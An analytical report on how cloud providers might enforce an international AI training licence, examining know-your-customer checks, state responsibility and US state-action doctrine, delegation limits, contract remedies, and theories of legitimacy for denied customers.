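# Legitimacy and due process when private cloud firms enforce international AI licences

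## How cloud firms would enforce an international AI licence

Training the most capable AI models takes enormous amounts of computing power, and some proposals for governing AI would regulate that power. An international agreement would require permission for any very large training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. This report calls that permission a *treaty licence*. The *licensing authority* is the national or international public body that grants, refuses, suspends or withdraws it.

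Companies would do much of the enforcement. A *compute provider* is any firm that rents out computing power for AI, and the *hyperscalers* are the few very large ones, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They would check whether customers hold a licence and turn away those who do not. In effect, a handful of private firms would decide on behalf of states who can build advanced AI.

No treaty creating an international AI licence is in force, so any description of how one would work has to draw on academic papers and company proposals, most of them written with the United States in mind. Enforcement by cloud firms would raise questions of *legitimacy* and *due process*. Legitimacy is the right to make and enforce rules, as distinct from the power to do so and from public acceptance. Due process is the procedure a person can claim before or after a harmful decision: notice, reasons, a chance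 to answer, an impartial reviewer and a remedy. Evidence on both has to come from related fields where private firms already carry out public rules, such as financial sanctions, export controls and content moderation.

### Why the data centre is a control point

According to Heim, Fist and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), developers train advanced AI models in data centres that hold tens of thousands of accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI. These data centres cost a great deal up front but get cheaper per chip as they grow, so developers often rent raw hardware and decide for themselves what to run on it. *Governing Through the Cloud* does not count selling access to a finished model as providing compute. It focuses on computing jobs that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

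Over the years, owning enough machines to train AI had become impractical for most developers, which pushed them to rent. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an estimate that the computing power used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, far faster than hardware became cheaper.

Some developers own the machines they train on, or have a close partnership with a company that owns them. Heim and colleagues cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. A rule that covered only arm's-length rental would miss a technology company that trains models on its own machines, so they want the rule to cover in-house supply too. A firm could then not escape it by labelling its own training as internal use. Egan and Heim lean the same way, though they leave the matter to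 further research. Covering in-house supply would have the slightly odd result that a hyperscaler inspects its own licence papers as well as its customers'.

Egan and Heim give a good reason to regulate the rental of chips rather than their sale. Once a chip is exported, the exporting state cannot take it back or control what the buyer does with it, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A cloud provider, by contrast, knows how much computing power each customer uses and can cut it off at any moment, so a government can set limits by quantity and change them later.

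### Four roles and a customer check

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles. As *securer*, a provider protects models, training data and other confidential material against theft and attack. As *record keeper*, it stores high-level information about who used how much computing power. As *verifier*, it actively checks identities, particular activities and some broad properties of the AI system. As *enforcer*, it limits or withdraws access for customers who do not comply. Separately, a provider must report to the authorities where the law requires it.

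Heim and colleagues give examples of how a customer can lose access through verification and enforcement. In one, the provider refuses access to developers who lack a licence for their system, which is a question of fact and easy to check. In another, the provider disables an AI system whose activity is "undesirable, uncontrollable, or in violation of regulations". Their illustration, a system that spreads like a computer worm, would be an easy case, but "undesirable" is a matter of opinion, and the provider would decide. They also describe verification as a check against regulations *or company policies*. If the provider uses the same process for both, a customer who is refused access may not know whether the reason was a public rule or a private one.

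The verifier's basic tool is the *know-your-customer (KYC) check*, which verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use the service for. Banks developed the practice, and Egan and Heim proposed extending it to cloud providers. When they wrote, American cloud firms had no obligation to verify who was renting advanced AI hardware. Their scheme would apply only above a threshold, measured in the total number of computational operations, which the government would revise as training methods became more efficient. Above it, providers would gather information on customers, look for fraud, keep records, and report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. The government could also order providers to deny service to "entities of concern", and Egan and Heim suggest updating American export rules so that firms on the US trade blacklist, the Entity List,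 could not rent above-threshold computing power.

In the 2023 scheme, the state decides who is dangerous and the firm looks for matches. This is a more cautious division of labour than in the 2024 paper, which Heim also co-wrote and which gives the firm noticeably more to do as an enforcer.

### The case for using cloud firms

Supporters of enforcement through cloud firms argue first that a licensing authority could do little without them. Frontier AI development happens mostly inside private companies, and governments learn about it largely from the companies' own reports. Heim and colleagues point out that these reports may be unreliable, since companies have more incentive to obscure results as the stakes rise. A compute provider is usually separate from the developer and has its own record of the computing it bills for.

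Cloud providers already collect data for billing, marketing and maintenance, and some of it would help them enforce a licence. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably use billing records and basic measurements of how the hardware is running to work out whether a job is a large training run and how much computing power it has consumed. The provider would not need to read the customer's code to do this. Egan and Heim add that providers charge by the chip-hour, which can be converted into total operations, so the quantity a licence would cap is close to one the provider already records.

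Without direct access to code and data, a provider cannot tell what data a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a required safety test. Further research on confidential computing, which might let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else, could change that. A customer can also try to disguise a training run, and Heim and colleagues list robustness against evasion among the unsolved problems. Their claim of feasibility is a fairly hedged expert judgement about existing tools.

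Cloud providers can also act faster than regulators. A regulator that discovers an unlicensed training run has to find the operator, obtain an order and get somebody to obey it, whereas a provider can suspend the account. If one believes that a single run could produce a model able to help somebody make a biological weapon, as experts cited by Egan and Heim warn, saving those days is the main reason to have providers enforce the licence.

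The provider also already has a contract with the customer, a payment method and a process for closing abusive accounts. Smith (2023), Microsoft's president, made this argument to a US Senate subcommittee in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, saying that leading cloud firms already look for malicious users, disable their accounts and screen new ones for fraud. A licence check would add one step to this existing process.

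Finally, the concentration of the cloud market, normally a worry, would make supervision easier. Few companies can host a frontier training run and few customers want one, so the authority could monitor all of them with a modest staff and leave ordinary cloud users alone.

Private firms already help enforce other laws. Airlines verify passengers' identities and deny boarding in cases that regulations specify. Banks keep records and block illicit transfers under internationally coordinated standards. Cloud firms themselves have legal duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material. These precedents and the advantages listed above make a strong case for having providers monitor training runs, but a weaker case for having them decide which runs to stop. Almost all of the advantages help a provider detect or stop a run, and none makes it good at judging whether the run should be stopped.

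### What became of the proposals

Record keeping got further in the United States than the other three roles. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for cloud firms to identify their foreign customers and to report when one trained a highly capable model. The Commerce Department published a draft rule to that effect in January 2024. Heim and colleagues proposed extending it to domestic customers, then adding verification and enforcement.

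President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This removed only part of the draft rule's legal basis, because the rule also relied on an older order about foreign hackers' use of American servers. But the rule doesn't seem to have led to a general duty, since the industry's best-known advocate of such a duty was still asking for one at the end of 2026.

In May 2023, Microsoft called for licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train and run them, along with a know-your-customer (KYC) framework like the one banks use, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). That September, Microsoft president Brad Smith told the Senate that he supported a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, which Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. He suggested that cloud operators know the customers who access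 a highly capable model on their machines, and that developers use only licensed cloud infrastructure. Under Microsoft's version, the cloud provider would therefore also need a licence, which it could lose.

On 8 December 2026 Smith renewed the call. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) describes a mandate for cloud vendors to screen clients who develop AI on their infrastructure and to report potentially questionable behaviour. The background is American concern that Chinese companies, cut off from the best chips, can rent them instead. Sina's *微软呼吁美国国会2027年上半年通过全面AI安全立法* (2026), a Chinese wire report on the same announcement, lists five measures:

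- legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous AI capabilities
- safety supervision and government evaluation of frontier models
- identity checks by cloud providers
- better preparation for AI accidents
- more international cooperation

Microsoft wants Congress to pass all this in the first half of 2027. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Smith also wants an executive agency with legal authority to impose safety standards, much as the Food and Drug Administration vets drugs.

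The two accounts of the KYC measure differ on whom providers check. The News International describes providers screening clients who *develop* AI, while Sina describes them verifying the identity of people who *use* AI models. Smith's 2023 testimony included the check on users. The difference is large in practice because a frontier training run has one customer and a popular model has many. A treaty licence for training runs needs only the check on developers.

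None of these proposals is an international licence. Both academic papers start with an American scheme that other governments would join or copy, and they treat adoption by other countries as essential because developers could otherwise move their work to a laxer jurisdiction. The proposals contain little about appeals. None of the four roles includes hearing complaints, and none of Egan and Heim's four main recommendations covers a customer who disputes a report or a refusal. Heim and colleagues do insist on customers' privacy and rights, and Smith told the senators that KYC would need balancing against privacy, free expression and other fundamental rights. But the safeguards developed in detail concern confidentiality, so they protect customers from a provider that learns too much but do little to help a customer whose provider makes a mistake.

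### The enforcement chain

Put the pieces together and an international licence would pass through six steps, with a chance of error at each.

A laboratory first applies to the licensing authority for a licence, stating who owns the laboratory, how large a training run it plans and where the run will take place. The authority may refuse on bad grounds or take too long to answer. A late answer can do as much damage as a refusal to a laboratory that has reserved thousands of chips for a fixed period.

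If the authority approves, it issues the licence and enters it in a register that providers can consult. A clerk might misspell a company's name, enter the wrong limit on operations or forget to record a renewal. A provider based in one state could also refuse to accept a licence issued by another state.

The provider then runs its own check, in which it looks up the licence, verifies the customer's identity and ownership, and asks about the planned use. An innocent customer can fail because it shares a name with somebody on a blacklist, or because the nationality of a minority investor worries the compliance department. The provider can also ask for more than the treaty requires and treat an unsatisfactory answer as a failed check.

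A provider may then refuse a customer at sign-up. The *denied customer*, meaning any person or firm that is refused computing power or loses it because of the licence rules, can in principle try another provider. But Egan and Heim want providers to collaborate so that nobody can evade the threshold by splitting a run among several of them, and they ask the government for guidance on how far antitrust law lets competitors share information for this purpose. Such sharing would catch evaders, but it would also let one provider's mistake spread to the others.

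A provider can also suspend a job that is already running, perhaps because the licence has lapsed or because the run appears to have outgrown it. Billing records may not be enough to tell whether a run is over the limit. For illustration, a customer who rents 10,000 chips for 90 days would be billed for 21.6 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the run cannot exceed about 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. No real job keeps every chip fully busy, and at 40 per cent of capacity the total is about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If the licensing threshold were 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the provider could not tell from the bill whether the run needed a licence. Measurements from the hardware would narrow the range, but a nervous provider might suspend the job without waiting for them. If the government has just lowered the threshold, a run that was lawful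 when it began could also exceed the new limit by the time it ends.

The last step, which the customer is least likely to notice, is the provider's report to the authority. The report does not itself restrict the customer, but it may lead the authority to open an inquiry, suspend the licence or add the customer to a list that every provider consults. The first provider's suspicion is then treated as an official fact.

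### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory of 60 people in a state that has joined the treaty receives a valid licence from its national licensing authority for one large training run. Three hyperscalers have enough chips to host the run, but two refuse without explanation.

The laboratory cannot tell what went wrong. The register may contain a typing error, or somebody on the laboratory's board may share a name with a person under sanctions. One hyperscaler may have made a mistake and the other copied it. Both may have decided that a small foreign customer is not worth the risk of a penalty, much as banks have closed the accounts of people who had broken no law. A hyperscaler that sells its own AI models might even prefer not to help a competitor. Each explanation calls for a different remedy from a different body, so the laboratory does not know which body to approach.

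The laboratory still has the third hyperscaler, which now knows, or can guess, that it is the only seller. The laboratory could also go back to its licensing authority, which would confirm that the licence is valid, but neither of the other two hyperscalers has denied that. It is much less clear whether the authority could make either of them honour the licence, because permission to train a model does not obviously include a right to rent the machines.

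## When a firm's refusal counts as an act of the state

The laboratory with a valid licence and two unexplained refusals needs to know whose decision it is disputing. If the hyperscalers alone made the decision, the laboratory has only a customer's limited rights. If the law treats a refusal as an act of a state, the laboratory may be able to demand notice, reasons and a hearing.

A hyperscaler could have refused in any of these situations:

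- It made a commercial choice. The law left it free to accept the customer, and it thought a small foreign laboratory was not worth the trouble.
- It obeyed a legal duty. A statute forbids renting out so much computing power to anyone who is not on the register, and the laboratory's name was missing.
- It exercised public authority. A statute gives compute providers the power to decide whether a planned run falls within its licence, and the hyperscaler decided that this one did not.

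The laboratory might well receive the same short email in all three.

Whether a refusal counts as the firm's act or the state's matters because constitutional rights mostly protect people against governments. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids any state to take away life, liberty or property without due process, and the Fifth Amendment puts the same limit on the federal government. Human rights treaties bind the countries that join them. Neither the Constitution nor these treaties oblige a company to explain why it turned a customer away. Lawyers therefore need a test for when private conduct counts as the government's, and international law and US constitutional law use different tests.

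### The international rules on state responsibility

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but lawyers generally regard most of them as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. A state is not normally responsible for what private persons do, but Articles 4, 5, 8 and 11 cover situations in which the laboratory might show that a state is responsible for the firm's refusal.

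Under Article 4, a state is responsible for whatever its organs do in their official capacity. A national licensing authority is plainly an organ, and the rank of the official makes no difference. After the Second World War, international commissions held states responsible for the acts of mayors and police officers. If a clerk's typing error kept the laboratory off the register, the state that runs the register is responsible for the error, whoever sent the email. Hyperscalers such as Amazon and Microsoft are real private companies, so they are not organs on any ordinary reading, although a state cannot avoid responsibility by disguising an organ as a private company.

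Article 5 is more promising. It covers a body that is not an organ of the state but that the state's law has empowered to exercise "elements of the governmental authority", provided the body is using that authority at the time. The Commission's examples include private prison guards and airlines with delegated powers over immigration. If a railway company has police powers, its use of them counts as an act of the state, but its ticket sales do not.

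Renting out chips looks like ordinary commerce, while stopping a run because it has exceeded its licence looks more like policing. But the Commission called this a narrow category. The law must specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority, and general regulation of what businesses may do is not enough. A statute would probably qualify if it made providers inspectors with the power to suspend a run, but probably not if it merely forbade them to serve unlicensed customers, since that would restrict providers without giving them any power. The Commission left "governmental" undefined, but suggested looking at what the powers are, how and why the state conferred them, and how far the firm must account to the government for using them.

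If Article 5 applies, it does so even where the firm has *discretion*, meaning room to choose among several decisions that the rule allows. Nobody has to prove that an official controlled the choice. Under Article 7, the state also remains responsible when the firm exceeds its authority or ignores its instructions. A hyperscaler that used its inspection powers too zealously would still be acting for the state.

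Under Article 8, a private party's conduct counts as a state's act if the party is in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, even if the conduct is not governmental in character. A refusal that carried out one of the government orders in Egan and Heim's scheme would therefore count as the government's act.

Control is harder to prove than an instruction. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that heavy American support for the contra rebels did not make all the rebels' conduct attributable to the United States. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser standard, "overall control", in *Tadić*, though that case did not concern state responsibility. Official guidance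 that makes a large cloud firm wary of foreign customers would probably meet neither standard.

If the government instead instructed hyperscalers to refuse unlicensed customers, one of them might refuse a licensed customer. A state that gives a private party lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully. So *over-compliance*, meaning refusing more customers or services than the rule requires, to be safe from penalties, could be the state's act under Articles 5 and 7 but usually not under Article 8. The outcome of the laboratory's case could therefore depend on how the legislature words the hyperscaler's role.

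Article 11 makes a state responsible for private conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by militants in 1979 became Iran's act only after Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue and other Iranian authorities complied. Approval alone is not usually enough, so an authority would probably not adopt the hyperscalers' refusals by telling the laboratory that the firms had behaved responsibly. It would adopt the refusals if it formally decided that they must stand.

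Even then, the laboratory would have to identify an international obligation that the refusal broke, such as a treaty promise to honour other members' licences. It would normally have to try the local courts first and then persuade its own government to bring the claim. The defendant would be the state whose law empowered the hyperscaler or whose officials instructed it. In practice that probably means the United States, and a small state might not want to bring a claim against it.

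### If the licensing authority is international

States might instead assign licensing to an international organisation. The Commission wrote a parallel set of rules for such bodies, the *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations*, under which an organisation answers for its organs and agents. An agent is any person or entity that the organisation has charged with "carrying out, or helping to carry out, one of its functions". The definition goes back to a 1949 opinion of the International Court of Justice, which gave the word its "most liberal sense". The definition is so wide that the Commission saw no need for separate equivalents of Articles 5 and 8.

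If the international authority itself appointed hyperscalers to check licences, the laboratory would have an easier argument against the authority than it has against a state, because it would need to show only that the hyperscaler was helping with one of the authority's functions.

The authority might well not appoint the providers, however. Under a more conventional treaty, its decisions would bind member states, and each state would pass a law binding its own providers, which would then be carrying out national law. Article 17 of the 2011 rules covers an organisation that gets around one of its own obligations by requiring its members to do what it could not lawfully do itself. But getting around an obligation implies intent, which the laboratory would probably struggle to prove from a refusal email.

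Member states bear more of the responsibility for a decision when they have some choice about how to carry it out. The European Court of Human Rights took this view in its 2005 *Bosphorus* judgment, after Ireland had impounded a leased aircraft under European rules that implemented UN sanctions. The court held that a state is fully responsible for acts that go beyond its strict international legal obligations. It found that Ireland had no such choice and ruled in its favour.

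It may also be difficult to find a body that will hear a complaint against the organisation. In 1987 the UN Human Rights Committee rejected a complaint against the Netherlands about the European Patent Office, because the Office's conduct did not fall within the jurisdiction of the Netherlands or any other state party. An international AI licensing office could be just as hard to challenge, although in *Kadi* and *Al-Dulimi* European courts did examine how UN sanctions lists took effect in Europe.

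The rules for organisations are also less firmly established than the rules for states. The Commission acknowledged that it had limited practice to draw on for some of them. The international lawyer Alain Pellet objected to copying so much from the rules for states. He thought this approach was probably acceptable for the law of treaties but "less defensible for responsibility".

### State action in American courts

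American courts ask a similar question under the *state action* doctrine. The Constitution guarantees due process only against conduct that a court can fairly treat as the government's. The most useful precedent for a cloud customer is *Blum v. Yaretsky*, a 1982 Supreme Court case about nursing homes.

The patients lived in private nursing homes in New York, and Medicaid, a public health programme, paid for their care. The homes chose committees of doctors to review whether each patient still needed that level of care. The patients sued the state officials who ran Medicaid, seeking notice and a hearing before a home discharged them or moved them to a lower level of care. They won in two lower courts but lost in the Supreme Court.

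The Supreme Court held that extensive regulation of a business does not make the business's decisions the state's. The state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it used coercive power or gave so much encouragement that the law must treat the decision as the state's. Approval or acquiescence by the state is not enough. A court may also find state action where a private body exercises a power that has traditionally belonged to the state alone.

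New York required doctors to complete a form that scored each patient's condition, and the justices disagreed about how much judgement it left to the doctors. The dissent thought the process was close to mechanical. The majority replied that other questions on the form called for medical judgement and that a doctor could admit a patient with a low score, so it concluded that the doctors had made the decision. The patients also argued that the state "affirmatively commands" the transfers. The Court did not read the regulations that way, but wrote that if the patients were right, "we would have a different question before us".

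A hyperscaler that refuses a customer because the register shows no licence comes close to that different question, because it is following a command and carrying out a *ministerial check*, which leaves no room for judgement. A hyperscaler that weighs up the customer's owners, plans and general risk looks more like the doctors. Oddly, then, a legislature that wanted to keep the Constitution out of licence enforcement would do well to give hyperscalers more discretion. Under Article 5 of the international rules, discretion makes no difference, so the same refusal could be an act of the United States in international law and a private matter in an American court.

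The laboratory could also argue that deciding who may train advanced AI is traditionally a job for the state alone. The Supreme Court's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) makes that argument difficult. New York City had designated a private non-profit to run the public-access channels on Manhattan's cable system. The non-profit suspended two producers who had made a film critical of it, and they sued for violation of their freedom of speech. They lost because governments have never been the only ones to provide a forum for speech. Justia's 2019 summary compares the city's designation to a government licence, contract or monopoly, none of which makes a private firm a state actor unless it performs a traditional, exclusive public function. The data-centre licences that Microsoft has proposed would not, by themselves, make a firm a state actor either.

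Governments have long decided who may hold dangerous things, which supports the laboratory's case a little. But governments have not traditionally licensed training runs, and the hyperscaler would reply that it only decides whom to rent to. Before the ruling in *Halleck*, the ACLU (2019), a civil liberties group, presented the case as a test of whether a government can escape the Constitution by privatising a programme while dictating what the private operator does. After the ruling, a government still seems to have some room to escape it in this way.

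A foreign laboratory faces a further obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. Renting chips in an American data centre might connect the laboratory to the United States closely enough to give it those rights, but it could hardly count on that.

### Pressure without an order

Officials can also pressure firms into acting without issuing a formal order. The National Rifle Association (NRA) sued Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, alleging that she had pressed banks and insurers to drop it because of its gun advocacy. In May 2024, the Supreme Court held unanimously that the NRA had plausibly alleged a violation of free speech, as SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* reports. The ruling let the suit continue but did not establish that the coercion had happened.

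Justice Sotomayor relied on a 1963 case in which a Rhode Island commission had pressured book distributors over publications it disliked. The Free Speech Center's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* quotes the principle that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly". Governments may still argue for their views, and the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the fine line courts must draw between persuading a private firm and coercing it.

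An official who hinted to a hyperscaler that its own data-centre licence would be safer if it dropped a certain laboratory as a customer might well cross that line. The laboratory could then sue the official, as the NRA did, without having to show that the hyperscaler was a state actor. But it would need evidence of a conversation that neither side wants to disclose, and it would have to show that the official meant to punish or suppress speech, such as public criticism of the treaty. To challenge pressure applied merely because it is foreign or risky, the laboratory would need another legal ground.

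### Limits on handing power to private bodies

A separate American doctrine limits how much public power a government can hand to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let some coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because those producers often had interests opposed to those of the people they regulated. Congress then created boards of coal companies that could only propose prices for a government agency to approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the agency.

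In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the same test to a private non-profit company that helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) run a telephone and internet subsidy. The company estimates how much money the programme will need, and telecoms firms pay in based on that estimate. The Court found the company subordinate to the FCC, which appoints its board, approves its budget and must approve its estimates before they take effect. The company may not make policy and must ask the FCC when a rule is unclear. Anyone with a grievance can have the FCC consider the matter afresh.

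Hyperscalers would fall short on most of these points. No government appoints Microsoft's board or approves its budget, and a refusal takes effect as soon as the hyperscaler sends it. *Carter Coal* is also an uncomfortable precedent, because some hyperscalers sell AI models in competition with the laboratories they would be refusing.

Hyperscalers can reasonably reply that they would not be governing anybody. The coal producers made rules that bound other firms by law, whereas a hyperscaler that declines to sell because it finds no licence on the register is obeying a rule somebody else made. This reply is much weaker if the statute lets the hyperscaler decide that a licensed run is too dangerous to continue.

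Congress could probably fix the constitutional problem easily by making every refusal provisional until the licensing authority confirmed it. The challengers in *Consumers' Research* complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Supreme Court answered that it did not matter how often the agency revised them, so long as nothing took effect without its approval. A licensing authority that confirmed every refusal within an hour might therefore satisfy the Constitution while giving the laboratory very little protection.

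Objecting to the length of the chain, in which states delegate to an authority that relies on firms, would not help much either. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about the FCC scheme, which a lower court had struck down on the theory that two delegations, each lawful by itself, could be unlawful in combination. The Supreme Court judged each delegation separately.

### The accountability gap

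All this raises the worry that the laboratory could go from one office to another and find nobody responsible. As an argument it runs:

1. If the laboratory complains to the state, the state can answer that the firm made the decision.
2. If it complains to the firm, the firm can answer that the law required the refusal.
3. Nobody else is responsible for the refusal.
4. Therefore nobody answers for it.

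The firm's claim that the law required a refusal and the state's claim that the firm chose it cannot both be true. If the law required the refusal, the state effectively made the decision and the firm only communicated it. The firm cannot blame the law if it was free to accept the customer. A judge hearing a case against both could determine what the rule required and reject the false excuse.

The laboratory may never be able to bring the state and the firm before the same court, because they may be in different countries. It also hasn't seen the firm's reasons for refusing, so a false excuse would work about as well as a true one because nobody could disprove it.

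A refusal that the law prompted but did not require is more troubling because it leaves a gap in accountability. The state can truthfully say that it never asked for the refusal, and the firm that it would have accepted the customer but for the law. Microsoft's suspension of services to the Indian refiner Nayara Energy in 2025, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner, was arguably such a case.

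The customer can sue the state over the rule itself when the rule or the register is at fault. The patients in *Blum* lost partly because they were not challenging any particular regulation. But the hypothetical laboratory may not object to the rule, which entitles it to train its model. Even if it got the rule struck down, the hyperscalers would still be free to refuse its business.

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to prevent private harm. The International Court of Justice held that Iran was responsible for failing to protect the American embassy even before it adopted the seizure as its own. The laboratory could argue that a government fails in a similar way when it relies on private gatekeepers without supervising them. It would first need to show that the government had a duty to protect it. International law has long required states to protect embassies, but a state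 would owe cloud customers such a duty only if the treaty or a human rights court imposed one.

### Suing the firm in contract

The invented laboratory has no contract with either hyperscaler, because both refused it at the start. The other reply, that the customer can sue the firm for breach of contract, therefore doesn't apply to it.

A customer is better placed if the provider suspends its job halfway through, but the provider will usually have written the contract. In the mid-2020s, Amazon's standard cloud agreement let Amazon suspend an account immediately if Amazon determined that the customer's use could expose it to liability. Amazon could also end the agreement for no reason on 30 days' notice. The agreement excluded compensation for lost profits and capped Amazon's liability at what the customer had paid for the affected service over the previous 12 months. Google's standard terms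 had a similar cap.

Under terms like these, a provider needs only to have seen a legal risk, and does not have to show that the law required the suspension. A new licensing regime with heavy penalties would create many such risks. The firm may therefore win even if the second premise is false.

A cap limiting damages to the fees already paid would also matter. For example, a laboratory that pays monthly for a three-month run costing $60 million, and loses access after one month, would have paid about $20 million. It could recover no more than that, even if it lost its investors because of the delay.

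A customer on this scale would normally negotiate its own contract, and could ask for advance notice, a narrower suspension clause or a higher liability cap. The laboratory of 60 people, with only one hyperscaler left to buy from, is in a poor position to ask for these. Some courts, depending on the country, will refuse to enforce a limit on liability against a customer who can prove the provider acted in bad faith.

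Legislators could weaken contract claims further. American law already shields banks from lawsuits over the reports they file on suspicious customers, and hyperscalers would surely want the same protection for refusing customers in good faith. If they got it, a customer with a valid licence who was refused by honest mistake could not win damages.

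## What would make the arrangement legitimate

A cloud company's refusal can be lawful at every step, and the laboratory can still fairly complain that nobody gave the company the right to decide who trains advanced AI. Courts can decide whose act the refusal was and whether anyone owes compensation for it. Political philosophy addresses whether the company, or the states behind it, had any right to make the decision.

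Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make and enforce rules, and legitimate only in the sociological sense if people merely believe it has that right. The laboratory is asking about normative legitimacy, which an opinion poll could not settle.

Buchanan and Keohane hold that normative legitimacy gives the people under the rules a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule. Suppose a provider wrongly turns the laboratory away, and the laboratory could still get its computing power by splitting the run among small firms that don't check licences. If the arrangement is legitimate, the laboratory ought to complain through the proper channels and wait, but otherwise it may have little reason to hold back except fear of getting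 caught.

Legitimacy also differs from effectiveness. If providers stopped every unlicensed run by refusing half of the licensed ones as well, the treaty would be very effective but not legitimate. Legitimacy does not require full justice either. Buchanan and Keohane think supporting only just institutions would be self-defeating, because governments disagree about what justice requires and can make little progress towards it without working institutions.

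### Why a signed treaty is not enough

Buchanan and Keohane argue that state consent is not enough to make an international institution legitimate. Many governments abuse their own citizens, and a government with no right to rule at home has no legitimacy to pass on to a treaty body. This objection applies to the simplest defence of the arrangement, which is that states agreed to it.

The consent of democratic states counts for more, but they think it is still not enough, because a weak democracy may have no real choice. Their example is the World Trade Organization, which a small country can stay out of only at serious cost. A country without large data centres would face similar pressure to join an AI treaty if staying out meant losing access to most of the world's advanced chips.

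Consent also weakens each time officials delegate. Voters elect a parliament, which approves a treaty that creates an authority. The authority relies on another country's law to bind a company, where an employee in the compliance department reads the laboratory's application. The voters consented to that employee's decision only in a very loose sense. Democratic governments also tend to neglect foreigners, because they answer to their own citizens, and foreigners would probably make up many of the customers that American cloud firms refuse.

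A worldwide vote would not solve the problem, because there is no global public that debates common questions and no global state to carry out the result. Buchanan and Keohane therefore strongly presume that legitimacy requires the continuing consent of rights-respecting democracies, and they add further conditions.

### Buchanan and Keohane's conditions

*Minimal moral acceptability* means that the institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the rights to physical security, subsistence and freedom from slavery. An AI licence would pass this test fairly easily, because losing a training run may bankrupt a laboratory but does not violate these rights of its staff.

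*Comparative benefit* means that the institution provides something people could not otherwise get. Its legitimacy comes into doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching would not be too expensive or disruptive. Defenders of enforcement by cloud firms therefore have to compare it both with no enforcement and with other ways of dividing the work, such as letting firms detect runs while officials decide whether to stop them.

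*Institutional integrity* fails when an institution repeatedly and grossly departs from its own declared procedures or goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, relaxed its lending conditions in the 1990s for countries with powerful patrons. A licensing authority that fined small providers for every lapse but overlooked the same lapses at Amazon would have the same defect. So would a treaty that promised licence holders they could train while the providers routinely turned them away.

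Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of the criteria and meets them more fully. They also say that holding an institution to account takes a standard of conduct, information about whether the institution meets it, and some power to penalise the institution if it does not. The World Bank had plenty of accountability in this sense, but mainly to its biggest donors. So outsiders must also be able to dispute who gets to hold the institution to account and by what standard.

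Outsiders can rarely inspect an institution themselves, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that they judge one that withholds information as a car buyer would judge a seller who won't let a mechanic look under the bonnet, and infer that it is hiding a problem. If hyperscalers published how many licence holders they had refused, and broadly why, researchers could look for patterns. If they persistently declined to publish even that, the public could reasonably presume the worst. Some secrecy is defensible, since details of how providers detect disguised training runs would help people disguise them, but a yearly count of refusals would reveal much less.

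The standard is based on persistent violations and patterns of conduct, so it has a serious limitation here: a licensing regime could meet it while treating one laboratory disgracefully. It can help a government decide whether to support the treaty, but it offers little to a customer who has been denied service.

### Participation, results and procedure

Political scientists who study the European Union also distinguish between input and output legitimacy. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, draws on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. *Input* legitimacy comes from participation, and people should obey because the rules express their own preferences. *Output* legitimacy comes from results, and people should obey because the rules solve problems that they could not solve alone.

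The legitimacy of an international AI licence would depend heavily on its results, because hardly anybody subject to it would have taken part in making it. But a safety agreement's success is hard to prove. If no catastrophe happens, supporters will credit the licences and sceptics will say that none was coming. The drawbacks would be easy to see, since every denied customer could point to a cancelled run.

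Results, in Scharpf's sense, include more than solving the problem. He also counts guarantees of individual rights and an independent judiciary, because government for the people needs protection against the abuse of power. A regime that prevented every dangerous run but offered no protection against arbitrary refusals would fall short even when judged by results, the standard that favours it most.

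Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), adds a third criterion to participation and results, the quality of the process between them, which she calls *throughput*. It covers how well the process works, whether it is open and accountable, and whether it includes the people with an interest in it. Good results can sometimes make up for little participation, and strong participation for poor results. Schmidt argues that good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either, but that corrupt, biased or incompetent procedure damages confidence in both.

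Schmidt was writing about the European Union, which has elections and a parliament, and her claim about compensation concerns what the public will accept. If it carries over to AI licences, a hyperscaler could not make up for a pointless or one-sided treaty by handling complaints well, but it could quite easily discredit a good treaty through carelessness.

### Two theories of rule through intermediaries

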